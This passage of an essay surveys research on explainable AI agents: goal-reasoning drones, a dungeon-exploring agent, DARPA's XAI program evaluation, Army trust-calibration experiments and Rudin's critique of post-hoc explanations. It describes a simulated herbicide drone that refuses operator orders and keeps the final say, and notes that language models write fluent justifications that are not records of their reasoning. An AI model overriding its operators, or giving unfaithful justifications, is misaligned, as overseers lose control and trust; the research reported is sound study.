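The 2018 paper on rebel behavior proposes explanations but does not test them, and the drone's answers are examples that the researchers wrote. Dannenhauer and colleagues acknowledged that earlier goal reasoning agents on human teams, including some by the same group, did not explicitly explain their behavior to their teammates. One was a robot meant to accompany soldiers, described in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* by Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015). It generated explanations to work out what its teammates were doing, so that it could choose a goal that fitted theirs.

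Another was an air combat agent that controlled simulated drones flying with a human pilot. Aha reports that fighter pilots who tried it in simulation generally assessed it positively and said it reduced their workload. People can therefore approve of a goal reasoning agent that doesn't explicitly explain itself, although their approval doesn't show that they knew when to rely on it.

### A drone that refused orders in simulation

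Some of the same researchers, including Aha, did build a rebel agent that gave reasons. In *The Ideal Rebellion* (2018), Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues simulated five drones spraying herbicide on invasive plants. The spray also killed any endangered plants nearby. A drone that saw one near its target told the operator it objected and why, and suggested other goals if it could find any. The operator could accept the objection or overrule it, but the drone had the final say.

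The researchers varied the density and mix of plants, how often the operator overruled objections, and how often the drones then gave way. They ran three tests for each combination. As the chance of the operator overruling an objection rose from 0 to 100%, the share of invasive plants killed rose by about 60 percentage points and the share of endangered plants saved fell by about the same amount. The drones' willingness to give way changed these shares by only about 20 points, partly because it mattered only after the operator had overruled them. When the researchers valued killing invasive plants and saving endangered ones equally, the drones' willingness to give way made no difference to the overall score.

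The experiment measured the effects of refusing but could not measure those of explaining, because the operator was a program that accepted or overruled each objection at random, with weighted odds, whatever reason the drone gave. Boggs and colleagues left open how an agent should explain refusing a goal that would do both good and harm.

### Learning the rules of a dungeon

Unlike the drone in these examples, an agent in an unfamiliar place may not know what its actions do, and its operator may have to ask why it is experimenting instead of working. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Aha (2018) designed an agent for such cases in *Towards Explainable NPCs*. NPCs are non-player characters, the computer-controlled figures in video games, and their unexplained behavior often frustrates players. The agent would take requests from a supervisor and explain each action by stating its current goal and plan.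 If it was trying things out, it would state "exploration" in place of a goal.

Molineaux and colleagues also proposed, but did not run, a useful evaluation of how well a supervisor understands the agent. A supervisor who understands the agent should stop asking for things it can't do, so better explanations should increase the share of requests that are achievable.

The experiment in *Learning from Exploration*, which DARPA supported, tested how the agent learns in Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, a grid-based video game. The agent began with no information about when it could move in each of eight directions. It recorded the game's state before and after each attempted move, and counted the move as a failure if nothing had changed. A separate program then searched for rules that fitted the successes and failures.

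To choose informative moves, the agent tracked contexts, which are combinations of facts about its surroundings. A context of three facts might be that the agent is on one tile, that this tile has a certain position, and that another tile has its own position. A context of five facts might add that the other tile has no wall and that it is one column to the west. For every context that applied, the agent counted how often it had tried each move, then made the move with the lowest count in any of these contexts.

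The rule it learned was that the agent can move southeast if there is a tile one column east and one row south of its own and that tile is not a wall. Learning this takes failures as well as successes, because an agent that has never walked into a wall has no evidence that walls block movement.

Dannenhauer and colleagues compared agents using contexts of up to three, four and five facts with an agent that moved at random, averaging the results over 20 runs of each agent. They used two rooms without monsters, one nine tiles by six and the other smaller, with 22 reachable tiles. They scored each of the eight rules from 0 to 1 by how accurately it predicted whether the agent could make the corresponding move, leaving out tiles from which every move was possible.

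After about 100 moves, every agent had at least 75% of the maximum total score, and after about 200, most had learned six or seven of the rules perfectly. With enough moves, every agent, including the random one, learned all eight. Choosing moves by context was better than moving at random for about the first 25 moves. After that, in the larger room, the agents using three and four facts fell behind the random agent, and the three-fact agent caught up only at around move 175. The five-fact agent learned fastest there for most of the test. In the smaller room, the differences were less clear. The experiment showed that an agent can learn readable rules from its own attempts, but it gave only mixed support for choosing moves by context.

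The explanation component was still a proposal. Each explanation would consist of a goal, a plan and one of four reasons. The agent might be acting on an urgent request despite gaps in its knowledge, or exploring because it could find no plan for a request. If it had no task, it might be visiting a new area or testing actions whose effects it couldn't predict. The researchers also hoped to show supervisors which actions the agent believed were available, which would reveal what it had failed to learn. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the movement rules.

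### Explainable agency and agents' intentions

These projects belong to an area that researchers came to call explainable agency. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley and colleagues (2017) used the term for an agent's general ability to explain its decisions. In one of their examples, a military robot abandons a high-priority goal for another, and its commander asks for a justification.

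In January 2024, Silvia Tulli and Aha published an edited book, *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*. The publisher's description defines explainable agency as keeping records of an agent's decisions, summarizing its behavior in terms people can understand, and answering questions about particular choices. It contrasts this with interpretable machine learning, which typically helps experts understand a learned model. According to the description, studies with human participants are the best way to evaluate explanations, and one chapter is titled "The Need for Empirical Evaluation of Explanation Quality". The book covers robots, chess and agents that learn by trial and error, but no chapter title mentions refusing or changing a goal.

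More recent work has also tried to explain why an agent dropped one aim for another, but by inferring its reasons from its observed behaviour. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 830 short drives by an autonomous car. They listed desires the car might have, such as keeping to its lane or letting a pedestrian cross. From the recordings, they estimated how likely the car was to fulfil each desire from each situation, and attributed to it the intention to fulfil any desire with a probability above 50%. They could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and the car was then 92.0% likely to fulfil the associated desire.

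This method doesn't need access to the car's software, but it can find only the reasons on the researchers' list. In one recording, the car braked when another vehicle cut in during its lane change. The method linked the braking to a tiny increase in the car's intention to move left. The car more likely braked to avoid a crash, but that desire was not on the list. If an agent kept a record of its own decisions, as Dannenhauer and colleagues wanted, explaining them would not depend on an outsider's guesses about what it might want. Montese and colleagues had not yet studied how their explanations affect people's trust.

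*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) examines how an agent ranks its aims. In Montese's example, a car intends both to change lanes and to stay safe, then puts safety first when another vehicle appears. The drone that flew home over the water faced a similar choice. Montese found no existing method that could explain how an agent handles several intentions at once. She is working on one that separates how much an agent wants an outcome from how achievable it is, since either could explain the agent's behavior. She also asks whether reliable explanations will always be possible, especially for agents that include language models.

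## The DARPA evaluation and the military case for explanation

Little of this work tested explanations on people. DARPA's explainable AI program, which began in May 2017 and was scheduled to run for four years, required such tests. Aha led the program's evaluation team.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) argue that the Defense Department needs more autonomous systems and that machine learning can supply them, but that the people who depend on these systems cannot see why the systems decide as they do. To use a system well, people need to know when it will succeed and when it will fail. Explanations can give them that knowledge and, with it, appropriate trust, which means relying on a system only when it is likely to be right. Gunning's 2017 case for the program also covered medicine, finance and law.

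Gunning and Aha describe two military users. One is an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items from large collections of images, video and text. The software often raises false alarms, so the analyst must decide which items to report as evidence and which to pursue, and needs to know why the software chose them. The other user sends an autonomous vehicle on missions, reads its explanations in a review after each one, and uses them to decide which tasks to give it next.

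The analyst needs to judge one recommendation now, while the operator, like the one managing delivery drones, needs a mental model that will still be accurate on the next mission. An explanation could therefore help one of them without helping the other.

Users clearly need to know a system's limits, but whether explanations teach them those limits is an empirical question. Gunning and Aha treated it as one, writing that measuring a model's explainability automatically would be convenient, but that only experiments with users could show whether its explanations work.

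### How the program tested explanations

Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked on problems like the analyst's, three on problems like the vehicle operator's, and three on both. Darrell, Aha's co-organizer at the first two IJCAI workshops, led the team at Berkeley. All 11 worked on machine learning, the narrow scope that Aha had remarked on in Delft. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and helped design the measurements.

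The Palo Alto Research Center's project addressed a problem close to the vehicle operator's. Its system controlled a simulated drone and drew a map that divided each flight into segments the system could explain. Other tools let users examine what the drone could do and predict how it would perform on a mission. The team planned to test the system with drone operators and analysts.

NRL was the program's independent government evaluator. In the first phase, however, the developers chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments, using a framework NRL had prepared with the psychologists. NRL could make the teams measure the same things, but a result from a video game is still hard to compare with one from a photo search. In the second phase, the developers and NRL were to choose the problems together.

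The framework called for four experimental conditions:

1. People use the explainable system with its explanations switched off.
2. They use it with an explanation for every recommendation, decision and action.
3. They use it with partial explanations, which helps to show which features matter.
4. They use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

The first two conditions use the same underlying system, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanations. The fourth shows whether the explanations make up for any accuracy lost in making the system explainable. Users may do better with explanations than without them and still do worse than people using the more accurate system that explains nothing.

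The teams also measured the accuracy of the learned model itself and five aspects of its explanations:

- **Goodness:** whether the explanation meets criteria that the psychologists drew from research.
- **Satisfaction:** how complete, useful and accurate users consider it.
- **Mental model:** how well users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations.
- **Task performance:** how well users do the job that the system is meant to support.
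- **Appropriate trust:** whether users know when to trust the system and when not to.

An invented example shows why appropriate trust needs its own measure. An operator reviews 100 routes proposed by a vehicle, of which 80 are good and 20 lead to a blocked road. The vehicle gives the same explanation for each, that the route is the shortest and its map shows no obstacles. The explanation is always true, but it doesn't change when the map is out of date, so it doesn't help the operator tell the bad routes from the good ones.

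| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Good routes accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Blocked routes accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 78 |

Trust and the number of correct decisions have both risen, but the operator has become worse at telling good routes from bad ones and now sends the vehicle toward 18 blocked roads instead of eight. If a blocked road means an ambush, the explanations have done harm. The operator made more correct decisions only because most routes were good and the operator accepted more of both good and bad ones. Accepting all 100 without reading them would have produced 80 correct decisions.

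This pattern is a reason to be cautious about older research. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), most earlier studies found that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they usually tested systems that were much more accurate than the people. With such systems, anything that makes people defer to the AI more tends to improve joint performance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

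*In Search of Verifiability* also distinguishes between grading reliance by outcome and grading it by strategy. Accepting a blocked route is always an error when graded by outcome, but it may have been reasonable as a strategy if the vehicle usually chooses better than the operator. An operator who loses a vehicle will care about the outcome, while a commander writing rules for a hundred operators may be able to judge only the strategy.

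### What the program found

The teams ran their studies with about 12,700 people, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of 2021 slides by Matt Turek of DARPA. Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse.

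The finding about wrong answers best supports Gunning and Aha's argument, because an operator most needs to catch a system's mistakes. But Turek's summary doesn't include effect sizes or the number of the teams' studies that support each finding. It also has no finding about appropriate trust. Its only statement about trust is that letting users advise a system raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. That result came from work on self-driving cars, in which advice also improved safety.

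About 10,800 of the participants, or 85%, took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Most of the evidence therefore probably comes from people who had little at stake and had never worked as analysts or operators. Turek also noted that measurements could change over time, which is a problem for any study that tests each user only once.

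In one study that did use specialists, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples that an algorithm had learned from, to explain how it detected a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. By the program's measures, they had a good mental model of the algorithm. But a radiologist who can predict the algorithm's answer without knowing whether it is right still can't tell when to overrule it.

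Other research offers a plausible explanation for the finding about hard tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage by reading either the passage or the AI's explanation. Both options took the same effort, and people just accepted the AI's answer. The researcher Vasconcelos suggests that people are more likely to think about an explanation when it is simpler than the task. If so, an analyst with 200 flagged videos will check explanations that take seconds to read and skip those that take as long as the video.

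### A robot with a faulty camera

An experiment funded by the US Army Research Laboratory gives more detail than DARPA's summary. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill asked people to search eight buildings in a simulated town. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died, and the team had to start the search again.

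The robot had six versions. Three were always right, and the other three had a faulty camera and sometimes missed armed gunmen. Within each group of three, one version gave only its verdict, one added a confidence level, such as "78% confident", and one added what each of its sensors had detected. Each participant did three missions with one version. The researchers analyzed results from 140 people, only one of whom was on active military service.

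With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to anything. With the faulty robot, they made a large one:

| Faulty robot | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability, from 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

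People who heard explanations trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the perfect one, whose trust rating averaged 6.36. That would be worrying on its own, but their decisions are more reassuring. The robot was wrong about one time in six, so a person who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. Both groups that received explanations did better than that, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. They followed more of its recommendations, but the increase was not statistically significant, which also suggests that they had not simply become more obedient.

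This result is good evidence for the military argument, but it depended on the kind of fault. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up hostile talk, and the conflict between the two lowered the robot's stated confidence. If all the sensors had failed together, the robot would have reported high confidence in a wrong assessment, and its explanations would have encouraged people to walk in unprotected.

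The experiment also shows the limits of asking people whether they understand. Participants who heard only a confidence level rated their understanding of the faulty robot's decision-making at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who heard no explanation. Yet a confidence level doesn't explain how the robot reached its decision. Those given the confidence level could decide when to wear the gear, but as Wang and colleagues pointed out, they could not have worked out that the camera was at fault.

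### A convoy and an ambiguous detail

In the invented example, the obvious remedy is for the vehicle to show how old its map is. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues reported that a similar detail backfired when they tested it at the Army Research Laboratory.

Sixty people, with an average age of 21, each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. In each of three missions, an agent suggested six route changes, two of them wrong. Participants had enough information from map symbols and a commander's messages to spot the mistakes, but they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions. The researchers measured complacency by counting how many of the six wrong suggestions each person accepted.

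A third of the participants saw only the agent's suggestions and accepted an average of 3.25 wrong ones. Another third also saw the agent's reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and accepted 1.14. The rest saw the reason and how many hours earlier the agent had received the information, and they accepted 2.65.

Wright and colleagues concluded that the extra detail was ambiguous and that people dealt with the ambiguity by deferring to the agent. The message gave the age of a bomb report, but the operator had to work out whether a four-hour-old report was out of date or the bomb might still be there.

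Here too, higher trust did not mean better judgment. The group that caught the most mistakes gave the agent the lowest average trust score, 54.4, compared with 58.6 from those who saw only suggestions and 61.6 from those who saw the age of the information. Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was statistically significant, but a designer choosing by trust score would have picked a version whose users missed more than twice as many mistakes as users of the best one.

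In a second experiment, another 60 people could see possible hazards on the suggested route as well as on the current one. When the agent gave reasons, it now listed every hazard and how it had weighed each. This time, access to the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, although ambiguous information still seemed to increase complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. One interpretation is that reasons help most when they give operators information they can't see for themselves. If so, designers need to know what else is on the operator's screen before deciding how much an agent should explain.

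### When operators have time to listen

Both Army experiments gave people explanations during the mission. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military research needs, distinguishes a live display of what a system is doing from an explanation of why it acted. Its committee thought that in fast-moving operations people would base their decisions mainly on the display, and that explanations would help them build a better mental model for next time. This view fits Gunning and Aha's vehicle operator, who studies explanations after the mission, better than someone with seconds to approve a route.

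But a lesson from the last mission is useful only if the system stays the same. The National Academies committee warned that learning systems can change their behavior, and that developers can update even conventional software remotely with little notice to the operator. An operator who has learned that a vehicle avoids soft ground may be wrong after the next update. The committee called for research on how to tell people quickly what has changed. The agents in Aha's work on changed goals explain why they departed from a plan, but this operator would need an explanation of how the agent's way of planning has changed.

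The committee also raised a problem specific to military and intelligence work, where an agent may have a sound reason that its operator lacks the clearance to hear. If a drone refuses a route because of a classified report, it must give an incomplete explanation or none. The committee noted that nobody yet knows how withholding reasons affects the people who rely on such agents.

### Rudin's objection

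Even a clear and timely explanation is no help if it misdescribes what the system did. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made this point as part of an objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that developers should build models people can understand in the first place.

Rudin began with a graph from DARPA's announcement of the program. It showed methods such as deep learning as the most accurate and hardest to explain, and simple methods such as decision trees as the least accurate and easiest to explain. She pointed out that the graph was not based on data and that its axes had no units. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of arrests, she wrote, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's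 electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data that they could correct.

Her other main argument concerns faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model computed. A common technique is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and to present it as the explanation. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even when the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, an imitation could reproduce its predictions using race, and a judge would then be told that the original used race when it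 hadn't.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal that nobody should deploy an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Few opaque models would meet this standard.

DARPA has a reasonable reply to Rudin on accuracy. Gunning and Aha called their version of the graph "notional" and wrote only that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. Building interpretable models was one of the program's three strategies, so DARPA was funding some of what Rudin wanted. The test problems relied heavily on images, video and vehicle control. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, although she argues that developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

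One of the program's own results supports her on that point. Turek reported that a Berkeley technique raised an image classifier's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The technique uses methods developed for explanation to check whether the classifier relies on the right evidence.

The reply is weaker on faithfulness. Another of the three strategies was to experiment on an opaque model and infer an approximate, explainable version of it, which is the technique Rudin criticizes. An approximation may be good enough for a developer looking for bugs. A vehicle operator needs it to be accurate in the rare situations where the vehicle fails, and agreement between the two models measured mostly on ordinary cases is little evidence that it will be.

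Aha's own agents avoid much of this difficulty. His underwater vehicle retreated from a vessel it had judged hostile, so reporting that judgment would be a faithful explanation. Rudin also suggests case-based reasoning as an interpretable model for complex problems. Neither approach removes the need for learned models in perception. An agent can truthfully report that it retreated because it judged a vessel hostile, even if its classifier had mistaken a fishing boat for a hostile vessel.

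People are poor at noticing bad explanations. MIT Technology Review describes a study of data scientists using tools that display how a model works. The tools sometimes helped them find missing data, but they often misread the displays and became too confident about deploying the model. This happened even when the researchers had altered the displays so that the explanations made no sense. If data scientists accept nonsensical explanations from tools made for their own work, operators may well do the same.

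Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, and that justification is generated text rather than a record of how the model reached its answer. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a study of evaluators who screened entries to a social impact competition with a language model's help. The model's recommendations influenced their decisions, and did so more when it added a written explanation. The effect was strongest when it recommended rejecting an entry. For Gunning and Aha's analyst, wrongly dropping a lead would be more dangerous than wrongly pursuing one, because the analyst will probably discover the mistake while pursuing a lead, but nobody goes back to one that was dropped.
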